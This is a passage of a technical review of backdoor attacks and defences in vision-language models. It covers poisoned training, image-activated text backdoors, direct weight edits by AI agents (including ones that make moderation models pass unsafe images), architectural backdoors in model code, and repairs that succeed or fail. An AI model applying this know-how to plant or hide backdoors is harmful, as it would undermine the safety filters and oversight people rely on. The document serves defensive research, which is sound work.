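They used LoRA to plant BadNet and Blended backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, with a fixed refusal as the target. On clean images, random text changed the answers and made the model less certain of its words. On triggered images, the model kept refusing with about the same confidence. In symbols, for almost any two questions q and q′,

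f(T(x), q) ≈ f(T(x), q′)

A detector called Trap on Text checks for phrases shared by the two answers and for an unusually small change in confidence. In all eight tests, it cut the share of triggered images that produced the refusal undetected from at least 91% to at most 0.3%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

This insensitivity arises partly because the attacker trained the model to give the same refusal to every question, so unsurprisingly one real question works as well as another. The new finding is that the model still refuses when the text makes no sense. A backdoor that adds an advert to a correct answer should behave differently, because the rest of the answer still depends on the question. BadVision should too, because its false answers fit the question.

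Rong and colleagues did test two attacks designed to evade their detector. When the attacker used several differently worded refusals, the detector reduced BadNet's ASR from 97.7% to 3.8%. The other attack required both a visual trigger and an unrelated word in the question. Random replacement would normally delete that word and switch off the backdoor, so the answer should change and the detector should fail. The detector still reduced ASR from 32.0% to 4.5%, but the initial attack was so weak that this result provides little evidence of how the detector would perform against a well-trained backdoor with a combined trigger.

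### Backdoors learned from text and activated by images

A language backbone can also contain a backdoor that it learned without seeing any images. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image can sometimes activate such a backdoor, even if the attacker doesn't poison the vision encoder or change the model again.

LLaVA-style models place visual tokens in the same sequence as text and process both through the same attention layers. The backbone converts a trigger word into a vector, e, and has learned to produce the target output when e is present. A visual token close enough to e should therefore have much the same effect as the word.

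For this to work, the backdoor must respond to e even when it appears among the visual tokens instead of in the question, and some picture must produce a suitable token. Wang and colleagues prove that such pictures exist if the encoder and connector are invertible, meaning any output can be traced back to an input. Real encoders and connectors generally aren't invertible, so the proof applies only to an idealised model.

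For the experiments, they fine-tuned 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families on text alone. They gave each model 16 separate backdoors, combining four kinds of text trigger with four target behaviours. They also tested Llama 3.2, which processes images differently. Averaging the results for the four backdoors that cause refusals gives these success rates for some of the models:

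| Model | Plain black image | Altered image input | Trigger in the text, plain black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 30.0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 5.3% | 8.8% | 98.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 20.9% | 44.0% | 99.3% |
| InternVL-3-1B | 10.1% | 37.4% | 95.1% |
| InternVL-3-2B | 21.1% | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 5.9% | 5.9% | 80.6% |

The first two columns of rates are for questions without a trigger. The altered image activated the backdoor in most of these models, but less reliably than the text trigger. It had very little effect on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, so a shared vector space does not guarantee that the attack works.

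The team altered at most 10% of the visual tokens. Their later analysis describes the alteration's strength by the number of token vectors replaced, so these results may mainly show how the language backbone responds to the replacement vectors. It is harder to determine whether a real picture can produce such vectors.

A separate test used 100 ordinary photographs for each of eight backdoored models. The attack succeeded on all 100 with LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, on 83 with InternVL-3-2B and on 48 with InternVL-3-1B. It succeeded on only four each with InternVL-3-8B and one Gemma-3-4B model. With the other three models, it found no working image within the computing limit. The models had different backdoors, so the numbers don't show which architecture is most vulnerable.

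Some of these successes may not depend on the hidden backdoor, because carefully altered images can sometimes make even a clean model produce a chosen output. A more general attack that didn't use the known text trigger also worked on three of the eight models, and on InternVL-3-1B it did better than the attack that used the trigger, with 71 images. Repeating both attacks on models without a backdoor would show how much the backdoor contributes.

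Llama 3.2 is the most interesting exception. It keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence, in a separate stream that text tokens access through dedicated cross-attention layers, so the argument from a shared sequence does not apply. The altered input had no effect on its average refusal rate. This supports the proposed explanation, but results from one model are not enough to rule out other causes. The text triggers also worked less well in Llama when an image was present.

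In these attacks, the language backbone stores the backdoor and recognises the trigger, and the image is another way to deliver that trigger. The attacker needs the model's weights and the original text trigger to make a suitable picture, so an ordinary photograph is unlikely to set off the backdoor. A user who compared the vision encoder with its public release would find no difference, because the training never changed it.

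## Backdoors written into weights or architecture without training

The attacks described so far used gradient descent to find the new weights. Someone who edits a model directly can choose exactly where to put the backdoor, as two studies from 2026 show. In one, AI agents rewrote between about 14,000 and 860,000 weights in small vision-language models, and put the decisive edits in different components in different models. In the other, researchers put the trigger detector in the code that runs the model, without changing the learned weights.

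An attacker who edits the weights or architecture directly can therefore choose where the backdoor resides, so defenders can't predict its location from experiments on backdoors learned through training.

### AI agents as weight editors

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, make the edits. Each worked as an agent that could write analysis code, run the target model and change its weights, but was told not to use training or gradients. The researchers set the target output and required a nearly invisible trigger, but let the agent choose where to edit.

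Three of the five target models were content moderators, which judge whether a picture breaks a written safety policy. The backdoor made them rate triggered pictures as safe. On clean pictures, their benchmark scores changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the edits.

| Moderation model | Agent | Weights changed | Share of model | Where the edits were concentrated | ASR |
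|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Opus | 23,757 | 0.003% | final language layers | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard-3B | Opus | 712,463 | 0.019% | early language layers | at least 98% |
| QwenGuard-3B | Mythos | 859,668 | 0.023% | early language layers | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Opus | 632,831 | 0.015% | final language layers | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Mythos | 13,829 | 0.0003% | vision encoder | at least 98% |

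(Anthropic's safety filters stopped Mythos from editing LlavaGuard.)

The backdoor made the other two models, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B, answer "1337" to questions about documents. The agents changed 0.014% of PaliGemma's weights and 0.003% of Qwen2-VL's. For comparison, LLaVA's projector, the smallest part that the training attacks modified, holds about 0.3% of that model's weights.

### A signal that crosses all three parts

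LlavaGuard and QwenGuard output their verdicts as text, and the agents used a similar design in both. Edits at the start of the vision encoder detect the trigger and produce a signal, which passes through the rest of the encoder and the connector in channels that ordinary images barely use. Edited parts of the language backbone respond to this signal by producing the attacker's text.

This backdoor is stored across the vision encoder, projector and language backbone, whereas connector-only attacks use just the projector. The encoder recognizes the trigger, and the language backbone produces the backdoored output.

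The editing tools logged every change, so the changed weights are known. The role of each edit is less certain because it comes mostly from the agents' own notes, though some measurements support those notes. In the QwenGuard model that Opus edited, the trigger signal inside the language backbone was about 10 on triggered images and never above 0.012 on clean ones. The agents deliberately created dedicated trigger neurons, mostly from neurons that were inactive or nearly inactive on clean images. *ProjLens* did not find dedicated trigger neurons in a trained projector.

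Qwen2-VL's ASR was only 78% on a set of scanned receipts, and most of the misses were on tall, narrow ones. In those cases, the model never gave its normal answer but wrote a garbled version of the target, such as "1 at 0n1337". It had evidently detected the trigger but failed to produce the target text correctly.

If the design works as described, the backdoor should need every component in the chain, and no single component should be enough to produce it. Restoring the original encoder, for example, should remove the signal that activates the edited language layers. Dabholkar and colleagues report no experiment that restores one component at a time, so this remains a prediction.

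### Two locations in the same model

The clearest evidence that the editor can choose a backdoor's location comes from ShieldGemma, where two agents with the same instructions put the backdoor in different places. ShieldGemma judges whether an image breaks the policy only by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". One agent, Opus, carried a trigger signal from the encoder to the last language layer, where an edited neuron raised the probability of "No" above that of "Yes".

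Mythos edited the vision encoder so that a triggered picture produced the visual tokens of a blank grey image. The unedited language backbone then classified the picture as safe, which would be correct for a blank image. As with BadVision, the encoder both stores the backdoor and detects the trigger. This design changed about one forty-sixth as many weights as the one Opus used. It works particularly well against a moderation model, since the tokens of any harmless picture lead to the verdict the attacker wants.

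*TrojanMaxxing* is inconsistent about the ShieldGemma run. It says that safety filters halted the run, but also that they blocked only the LlavaGuard run, and it reports full results for the finished ShieldGemma model. The low edit count is consistent with a change to the encoder alone, but the released weights are worth checking.

The account of LlavaGuard is also unclear about which layers were edited. According to one passage, the edits are in the final language layers, but according to another, the neurons that produce the target text are in one of the first layers. Both could be true if the agent edited both the first and final layers of the language backbone. The table's totals don't show how many edits were made in each component.

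Each agent edited each model only once, so the different choices may reflect chance as much as the agents' preferences or the models' designs. But the ShieldGemma pair shows that neither the model nor the target output restricts the backdoor to one location.

### How little has to change

A parallel study compared direct editing with poisoned training on the same model. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five language models to plant backdoors in two small image classifiers and a text model that sorts news articles. The editors had no task data and couldn't run the target model. These are the results for the text model, starting from the same clean fine-tuned version:

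| Method | Weights changed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning of all weights | 99.84% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Direct edit by GPT-6 Astra | 0.02% | 100% | 94.5% |

Changing six weights was enough to install a backdoor in the simplest image classifier. A backdoor therefore doesn't require the diffuse updates seen in the training experiments, which occur largely because gradient descent adjusts nearly every trainable weight.

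The result also depends on which language model makes the edits. All five succeeded on the simplest classifier, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets.

### An audit of the weights

Edits this concentrated may be easier to find than a trained backdoor. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to the weights of each model and asked it whether anyone had edited them. The agent couldn't run the model and had no clean copy, sample images or triggered images. It flagged every edited model and none of the originals.

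The auditor found backdoor traces in each component. In the vision encoder, some of the filters that first process image patches had been altered. In the connector, altered weights carried signals through otherwise inactive channels. In the language backbone, some weights pointed toward the output vectors of target words such as "Safe" and suppressed alternatives such as "Unsafe". A few layers also had unusually large weights or low-rank changes, while neighbouring layers looked smooth. Clean models can also have large weights, so the auditor checked whether these formed a separate path to a single output word.

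The study doesn't state how many models the agent audited, but its results cover only seven edited models and five originals. Even if these were independent random samples, detecting all seven edited models would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%, at the 95% confidence level. Raising no false alarms on the five originals would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. The seven edited models also came from only two editing agents working under the same instructions, so the auditor may have learned little about how other attackers would edit a model.

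A much larger audit of text-only models was less successful. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested 114 edited and 103 clean models, with fewer than ten altered neurons in each edited one. Their auditors had more access, because they could also run the models:

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
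|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Astra almost never gave a verdict on a clean model, so it could flag backdoors but not confirm their absence. The visual backdoors may have been easier to detect because a signal that passes through three components leaves traces in all of them, whereas Zeng and colleagues edited only one layer. No one has tested the same auditor on both kinds of model.

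Other attempts also had trouble recognising clean models or scaling to large ones. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored text models correctly. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to detect backdoors from weights. It detected unfamiliar backdoors fairly well in tiny networks, but feeding in whole weight matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters. LlavaGuard, the smallest of the moderation models, has 890 million parameters.

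There is also little reason to expect the visual audit to work on trained backdoors, which may lack the signs it relies on. In a test on text models, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra compare two small add-ons, one backdoored, by reading their weights without programming tools. It chose correctly 13 times out of 32 at one reasoning setting and 17 at another, no better than guessing.

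No audit of this kind can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a theoretical result that weights edited to contain some backdoors are computationally indistinguishable from clean weights.

### Trigger logic in the model's code

Besides its weights, a downloaded model needs code that defines how the layers connect and what each one computes. For well-known designs, this code usually comes from a standard library, but many publishers ship their own, which runs on the user's computer when the model loads. An architectural backdoor puts the trigger logic in the code that defines the model.

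In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) built architectural backdoors into LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The added code checks the user's text for a trigger word. If it finds one, it adds a fixed vector to the language backbone's internal state, which pushes the model toward the attacker's goal. Otherwise it adds zero, so performance on clean inputs stays the same.

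When the trigger was the word "image" and the goal was a refusal, the attack success rate was at least 98.7% in LLaVA and 100% in Qwen3-VL. Another version made both models call nearly every harmful picture harmless. The researchers chose which layer to apply the vector to. For refusals they used layer 14 in LLaVA and layer 24 in Qwen3-VL, and for a backdoor that misidentifies cars as BMWs they used layer 28 in LLaVA and layer 32 in Qwen3-VL.

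A word alone triggers these backdoors, so they are not visual backdoors in the sense used so far. They are relevant here because they leave the learned weights unchanged. Subtracting the original learned weights from those of the backdoored model would give zero everywhere. The detector has no learned parameters, and the vector is stored in the model file as a fixed entry that training never updates. Tools that list only trainable parameters therefore omit the vector, but comparing the complete files would reveal it.

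There is no good answer to which weights store this backdoor, because it depends on both the vector and the code that adds it. The code detects the trigger outside the vision encoder, projector and language backbone, by comparing token IDs directly. The later layers of the language backbone still produce the output, using their original weights to respond to the shifted state. Further fine-tuning can't teach the detector to ignore the trigger, but it might change how those layers respond to the vector.

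Reading the code is an unreliable way to find the backdoor. Briglia and colleagues showed 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the relevant files for Qwen3-VL and BLIP, an image-retrieval model. Before they were warned, none of them raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version for each model. After a warning, one of the 14 found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. The group was small, but the participants had an easier task than real reviewers, who would first have to work out which files to read.

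Monitoring the model while it runs worked better. A detector that measures how the internal state changes from layer to layer caught all 500 triggered prompts in Qwen3-VL, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, it caught 92.4% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on 9.9% of clean ones. An attacker could make the change harder to detect by spreading it over several layers.

### A visual version that survives retraining

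Image triggers can work this way too, at least in classifiers. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection that carries the raw image directly to a later layer, along with fixed operations that respond to a small checkerboard. The direct connection is essential because the attacker can't know what the layers in between will do to the trigger once someone retrains them.

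The team then discarded all the weights and retrained the classifier from scratch on a different set of images, which is the most thorough test of whether weights store a backdoor. Backdoors from poisoned data and from hand-edited weights disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance whenever the checkerboard was present. Childress and colleagues report a similar result from a later study by Langford and colleagues, in which an architectural backdoor kept an ASR of 96.2% after retraining, while an ordinary one fell below 2%.

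The 2022 attack could make the classifier fail but couldn't control which wrong answer it gave, and a reviewer could look for the unusual connection from the input. However, Childress and colleagues also describe attacks that tamper with the compiler, the program that converts a finished model into a form that runs on particular hardware. The tampered compiler inserts the trigger detector during conversion, so a user who inspected the weights and source code would find nothing wrong.

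## Freezing, replacing or retraining a component

Restoring the original weights of every altered component is the only one of these repairs certain to remove a backdoor, but it also erases whatever those components gained from legitimate fine-tuning. Freezing a component only keeps it from changing during one training run. Retraining a poisoned projector on clean images has given contradictory results. The same standard attack survived almost intact in one 2026 study and disappeared in another.

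### What freezing rules out

A frozen component can't pick up a backdoor from the training data, but the components that the developer does train still can.

| Frozen during fine-tuning | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | New backdoors in the encoder, such as BadVision's | Backdoors in the projector or language backbone, if the encoder already passes on a trace of the trigger |
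| Projector | New backdoors in the projector, such as TrojVLM's | Backdoors in the encoder or the language backbone, such as the *BackdoorVLM* refusals |
| Language backbone | New backdoors in its layers, such as ImgTrojan's memorised jailbreak prompts | Projector backdoors, especially those with short or familiar targets |

Freezing the encoder also limits the attacker's choice of trigger. In *ProjLens*, for example, the two smallest triggers failed when only the projector was trainable. But an attacker who knows which encoder the victim uses can design a trigger that the encoder represents clearly, as in the VL-Trojan attack.

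Freezing a component doesn't help if the downloaded model already contains the backdoor. A developer who freezes a BadVision encoder keeps its backdoor intact. Freezing also doesn't stop someone from editing the finished model file, because backdoors can be planted without any training, as Dabholkar and colleagues showed.

### A defence for partly frozen models

In *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied how much protection a mostly frozen model needs. They used Otter, an open assistant with a CLIP encoder and a language model of about one billion parameters. They poisoned 1% of the data and trained only the connector and the layers that convert words to vectors and back.

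Their defence, RobustIT, keeps the same parts frozen but changes how the others learn. One change adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α · ‖H(x) − H(A(x))‖²

H(x) is the connector's output for image x, and A flips the image or slightly changes its colours. The penalty discourages the connector from relying on details that such changes disturb, and a similar term covers small changes to the text. The other part of the defence tracks each connector channel's activity and switches off the most active half, because the team had found unusually strong activations in poisoned connectors.

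| Attack | Trigger | Flickr30k, ordinary training | Flickr30k, RobustIT | COCO, ordinary training | COCO, RobustIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | corner patch | 13.9% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| SIG | sinusoidal pattern | 26.7% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 0.9% |
| Blended | faint picture over the whole image | 90.6% | 0.8% | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| SSBA | hidden pattern | 84.8% | 0.0% | 81.4% | 0.9% |
| FTrojan | optimised pixels | 60.9% | 0.1% | 60.5% | 1.1% |
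| TrojVQA | image and text | 99.0% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.9% |
| VL-Trojan | image and text | 97.2% | 3.4% | 99.1% | 0.4% |

Freezing the encoder and the core of the language model did not prevent backdoors, since ordinary training still produced attack success rates of up to 99%. The highest rates come from attacks that use a text trigger as well as a visual one, and the trainable word vectors may have stored part of those backdoors. But Blended, which uses only a visual trigger, also exceeded 90%.

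RobustIT reduced the success rate of nearly every attack to about 1%, which was Otter's false-alarm rate on COCO without poisoning. The connector still learned, as the caption score on clean Flickr30k data rose from 36.1 to 54.1 with the defence.

In a separate test with VL-Trojan on COCO, the image-and-text penalty alone reduced ASR from 81.9% to 3.3%, switching off channels alone reduced it to 8.0%, and combining them reduced it to 0.6%. Training took 14% longer. Undefended ASR was 81.9% in this test but 99.1% in the main experiment, so results can vary considerably between runs of what seems to be the same attack.

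Both sets of models had the same parts frozen, so the experiment doesn't measure how much freezing contributed. It also tested only existing attacks. An attacker could vary the trigger's colour and position in the poisoned data to match the image changes the defence uses, and the penalty might then be much less effective.

### Restoring the original weights

A vision-language model consists of an encoder, a connector and a language backbone, written (E, C, L). If an attacker changes only the connector, the victim has (E, C′, L). Putting C back restores the exact model that existed before the attack. If that model was clean, no experiment is needed to show that the backdoor is gone.

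The same reasoning settles several other cases. Restoring a part that nobody altered changes nothing. The outcome is uncertain only when the attacker altered several parts and the user restores some of them:

| Altered part | Restore encoder | Restore projector | Restore language backbone | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | removed (certain) | no effect (certain) | no effect (certain) | BadVision's encoder kept an ASR of 100% with the projector and backbone of LLaVA-1.5-13B |
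| Projector | no effect (certain) | removed (certain) | no effect (certain) | the original LLaVA had an ASR of 0% for all four *ProjLens* attacks |
| Language backbone | no effect (certain) | no effect (certain) | removed (certain) | none |
| Projector and language backbone | no effect (certain) | untested | untested | none |
| All three | untested | untested | untested | none |

The projector-and-backbone row matters most in practice, because ordinary fine-tuning often changes both. Restoring both would certainly remove the backdoor. Restoring only one breaks a backdoor that needs both, but leaves a backdoor that either part can produce alone. No one appears to have published an experiment that restores whole components one at a time in a model where both were changed.

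The price is everything else the altered parts learned. For a projector-only attack, the original model's scores show exactly what the user would have after the swap. These are the *ProjLens* results on clean inputs, with CIDEr multiplied by 100:

| Task | Poisoned projector | Original projector restored |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, answer accuracy | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| Flickr30k, CIDEr | 92 | 24 |
| COCO, CIDEr | 95 | 80 |
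| VLBreakBench, harmless answers | 99.2% | 25.0% |

Part of the drop in CIDEr reflects caption style. The last row shows a more serious loss, because the poisoned fine-tuning had also taught the model to refuse harmful requests that came without the trigger. Restoring the projector would remove both the jailbreak backdoor and most of those refusals, so the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on trusted data.

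### Restoring only some channels

A partial restoration might keep more of what the model learned. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* tests this with Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), which resets a fixed fraction of a projector layer's output channels to their original values. Each output channel is one row of the layer's weight matrix plus one bias.

To choose which channels to restore, PSR multiplies each channel's output by θ(1 + δ), where θ starts at 1 and δ is a small disturbance. It alternates between finding disturbances that increase the model's error on clean images and adjusting θ to reduce that error. Channels that are easily disturbed end up with a low θ, and PSR restores those with the lowest θ in each layer. The method is based on the observation that LLaVA projectors poisoned with BadNet, Blended or TrojVLM were more sensitive to small disturbances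 than a clean projector.

The captioning experiments on COCO include a useful control, which restores channels chosen at random:

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, no repair | Random channels | PSR | Qwen3-VL, no repair | Random channels | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 99.3% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| Blended | 95.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| ISSBA | 97.2% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 38.3% | 0.0% |
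| TrojVLM | 93.5% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 0.3% |
| VLOOD | 98.7% | 34.1% | 0.3% | 91.5% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 92.4% | 16.9% | 0.6% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 0.0% |

PSR worked in every case, and LLaVA's caption scores stayed between 120 and 123. On LLaVA, though, random restoration did about as well as PSR against three of the six attacks. PSR's careful selection mattered much more on Qwen3-VL.

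The random result makes sense if the backdoor's effect is spread over many channels, which would also fit with *ProjLens* finding no dedicated trigger neurons. Each restored channel would then slightly weaken the push toward the target phrase. The model outputs the phrase only if the total push is strong enough, so restoring some channels can stop the attack completely while barely changing the captions.

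### Why a different encoder needs a new connector

If the user doesn't trust the encoder and replaces it with a different model, rather than the original version of the same one, the old connector won't work, because the output numbers mean different things in different encoders. For example, encoder A might output (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat, while encoder B does the reverse. Both separate the animals perfectly, but a connector trained on A would pass B's dogs to the language model as cats.

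Real encoders differ in far more complicated ways, and many produce vectors of a different length, which don't fit the connector's first matrix. The developer therefore has to train a new connector, as in LLaVA's first training stage. That discards any backdoor in the old connector too, but poisoned data in the new training set could plant another. Replacing the language backbone with an unrelated model creates the same problem at the connector's output.

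An encoder altered by BadVision is easier to replace if the clean CLIP original is available. The attack barely changes the encodings of clean images, so a connector trained on the altered encoder should work reasonably well with the original, though this is also untested.

### Comparing a model with its public release

To know which row of the restoration table applies, a user has to find out which parts differ from the original. The quickest test is to compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the checksum. But a checksum doesn't show which weight changed, and a fine-tuned model's checksum will differ from the original's anyway.

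Comparing the weights component by component is more informative. If a contractor claims to have trained only the projector, the encoder and language backbone should match the public versions exactly. The comparison covers every weight, so it detects even small edits.

Some differences are harmless. For example, storing the weights at lower precision changes nearly all of them slightly, so the user should convert the public copy in the same way before comparing the two.

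Comparing a component with its original is much less useful when fine-tuning was supposed to change it. A fine-tuned projector or a language backbone adapted with LoRA differs from the original whether or not it was poisoned. The difference therefore doesn't show whether the component is backdoored, but restoring the original would remove any backdoor in it.

In other cases there is no suitable original. The publisher may have trained the component from scratch, or the public release may be poisoned, as in the BadVision scenario. A checksum from the same web page as a poisoned file would match that file, so checking it would not reveal the poisoning. Comparing only the learned weights also misses a backdoor in the model's code.

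### Combining parts of several models

Users who have no clean original may still have several models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Averaging two of them gives

W = W₀ + (ΔWₐ + ΔW_b) / 2

where W₀ holds the shared original weights. If only model *a* contains a backdoor, averaging halves the update that carries it. Module switching instead takes each matrix whole from one model or the other. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, explain the idea with a network of two linear layers. Ignoring a small term, fine-tuning model *a* changes the network's overall effect by

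W₂ΔW₁ₐ + ΔW₂ₐW₁

A hybrid that takes its first layer from *a* and its second from *b* keeps only the first half of this expression and the second half of the corresponding expression for *b*. A backdoor that needs both halves of the same expression should fail.

For real transformers, the method searches for an arrangement in which neighbouring modules come from different models. It then builds several hybrids and uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among them. Li and colleagues tested it on text and image classifiers, where the average ASRs included:

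| Models combined | Averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Text: one clean, one with BadNet | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Text: BadNet and a word-substitution attack | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| Images: BadNet and WaNet | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Images: BadNet and a physical-object trigger | 39.6% | 18.5% |

In the image tests on CIFAR-10, clean models had an ASR of about 10%, so both methods practically eliminated the BadNet and WaNet pair. On text, however, averaging a backdoored model with a clean one still left an ASR of 39%.

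Adding more models dilutes each backdoor further. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tests an attack on text-only models meant to work after merging. Its attack success rate was 91.7% when two models were averaged, 87.5% with three, 16.7% with four and zero with six or seven. These figures are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a very small test set.

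No published work seems to have tested module switching or weight averaging as a defence for vision-language assistants. The simplest form of module switching would combine one vendor's projector with a second vendor's language backbone, both adapted from the same LLaVA model. If each vendor's model had a backdoor that depended on both parts, the swap might break both backdoors. But if the first vendor had poisoned its projector and the second its language backbone, the hybrid could inherit both backdoors.

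### The conflict over clean fine-tuning

Continuing to train a poisoned projector on clean images is the obvious repair for someone who wants to keep what it has learned. Three 2026 studies tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with COCO captions. The table gives ASR before and after:

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* |
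|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.4% → 98.4% | 100% → 0% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| Blended | 97.9% → 93.2% | 99.9% → 0% | 95.4% → 0% |
| ISSBA | 98.4% → 83.6% | 99.5% → 0% | 97.2% → 1.8% |
| WaNet | 98.6% → 96.3% | 99.1% → 0% | 92.4% → 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% → 96.1% | 99.9% → 4.2% | 93.5% → 93.5% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% → 28.3% | 99.6% → 0.3% | 98.7% → 98.7% |

This is not a dispute between rival laboratories, as two researchers, Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng, worked on all three studies.

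Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used almost the same repair recipe. Both trained the projector on 1,000 clean examples for two passes, with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0002. Their BadNet attacks also both used about 300 poisoned images, which made up 10% of 3,000 examples in one study and 5% of 6,000 in the other.

Yang and colleagues always put the BadNet patch in the upper-left corner, while Zhang and colleagues placed it at random. A projector might learn a fixed patch more firmly because the encoder represents it in much the same way every time. But this can't explain the whole conflict, because Zhang and colleagues used a fixed corner patch for TrojVLM and VLOOD, and fine-tuning nearly eliminated those attacks too.

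Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues measured ASR with FastV discarding most of the visual tokens. BadNet had an ASR of 100% with and without FastV, so FastV doesn't disable an intact backdoor, but it could affect a weakened one. If fine-tuning made the trigger attract less attention, FastV might discard the trigger's tokens and make a partly working backdoor fail completely. If the trigger's tokens survived, discarding other image tokens should help the attack. Running the same fine-tuned models with all 576 tokens would show whether FastV changed the results, but neither study reports this test.

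In the third study, local patch triggers survived fine-tuning and triggers that affect the whole image did not, but Yang and colleagues found that two whole-image triggers, Blended and WaNet, also survived. The third study's fine-tuning otherwise hardly changed the model. Caption scores moved by no more than 0.2 points, and BadNet's ASR fell by only 0.02. It is hard to see why so small a change would erase Blended completely.

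The backdoors in the experiments by Yang and colleagues survived clean fine-tuning, and weak training doesn't explain this, since the BadNet model's caption score rose from 121.5 to 134.6. On question answering, clean fine-tuning raised BadNet's ASR from 92.3% to 99.2%. Clean fine-tuning was more effective on Qwen3-VL but sometimes badly damaged the model. It cut Blended's ASR on question answering from 97.5% to 0.2%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 83.6% to 8.7%.

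Clean fine-tuning is therefore no more reliable for repairing a projector than it was for repairing the BadVision encoder, probably because the clean data contain no triggered images in either case.

Retraining on clean data gave mixed results in ImgTrojan, where the language backbone was also trainable. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data. In the two-round attack, ASR fell from 83.5% to 20.3% for the Anti prompt but rose from 28.1% to 39.6% for Hypo. They conclude that the backdoor is hard to erase. But 20.3% is about the rate at which the original LLaVA answered harmful requests without a jailbreak prompt, so the Anti backdoor may have been erased. Tao and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the Hypo model more willing to answer. The training may also have undone the resistance to the Hypo prompt that the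 model had acquired during poisoning.

### Pruning a projector

Pruning sets suspicious neurons or channels to zero instead of retraining or restoring them. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest, ANP removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, and CLP removes channels with unusually large weights.

Yang and colleagues found that none of the three methods, Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP, was reliable. On LLaVA captions, Fine-Pruning cut BadNet's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.6% but left Blended's at 86.9%. ANP left BadNet's ASR at 74.2%, and CLP left it at 59.8%. On Qwen3-VL, every captioning attack still had an ASR above 93% after either ANP or CLP.

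Other studies report different numbers for the same methods. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* reports that CLP reduced BadNet on LLaVA to 0.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' FastV tests, ANP reduced BadNet to 1.4% but left Blended at 47.0%. *CBV* (2026), which presents an attack whose poisoned examples keep plausible captions, reports that pruning up to 10% of neurons did not affect the backdoor, although clean performance had begun to fall.

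### A backdoor that works only after token pruning

Attackers can also exploit methods like FastV, which discard visual tokens to save computation. Zhang and colleagues built StripWake, a projector backdoor that stays inactive when the language model receives all the visual tokens and activates when the user discards most of them. They trained the projector on clean and triggered images, each with all tokens and with a reduced set, so that the model would output the target phrase only for triggered images with the reduced set.

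The trigger is a pattern over 5% of the image patches. In one example, it received 15% of the attention paid to the image when all 576 tokens were present and 59% when only 64 remained. On COCO, the attack success rate was 0.3% with all tokens and 99.8% with FastV pruning, so someone who tested the model without token pruning would conclude that it was safe.

StripWake also resisted repair better than the older attacks. Its ASR under FastV was still 67.1% after clean fine-tuning, and 53.3% when the defender also used FastV during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning provides little signal about a backdoor that needs both the trigger and token pruning. That can't be the full explanation, because fine-tuning removed the older attacks in the same tests, even though clean images don't contain their triggers either.

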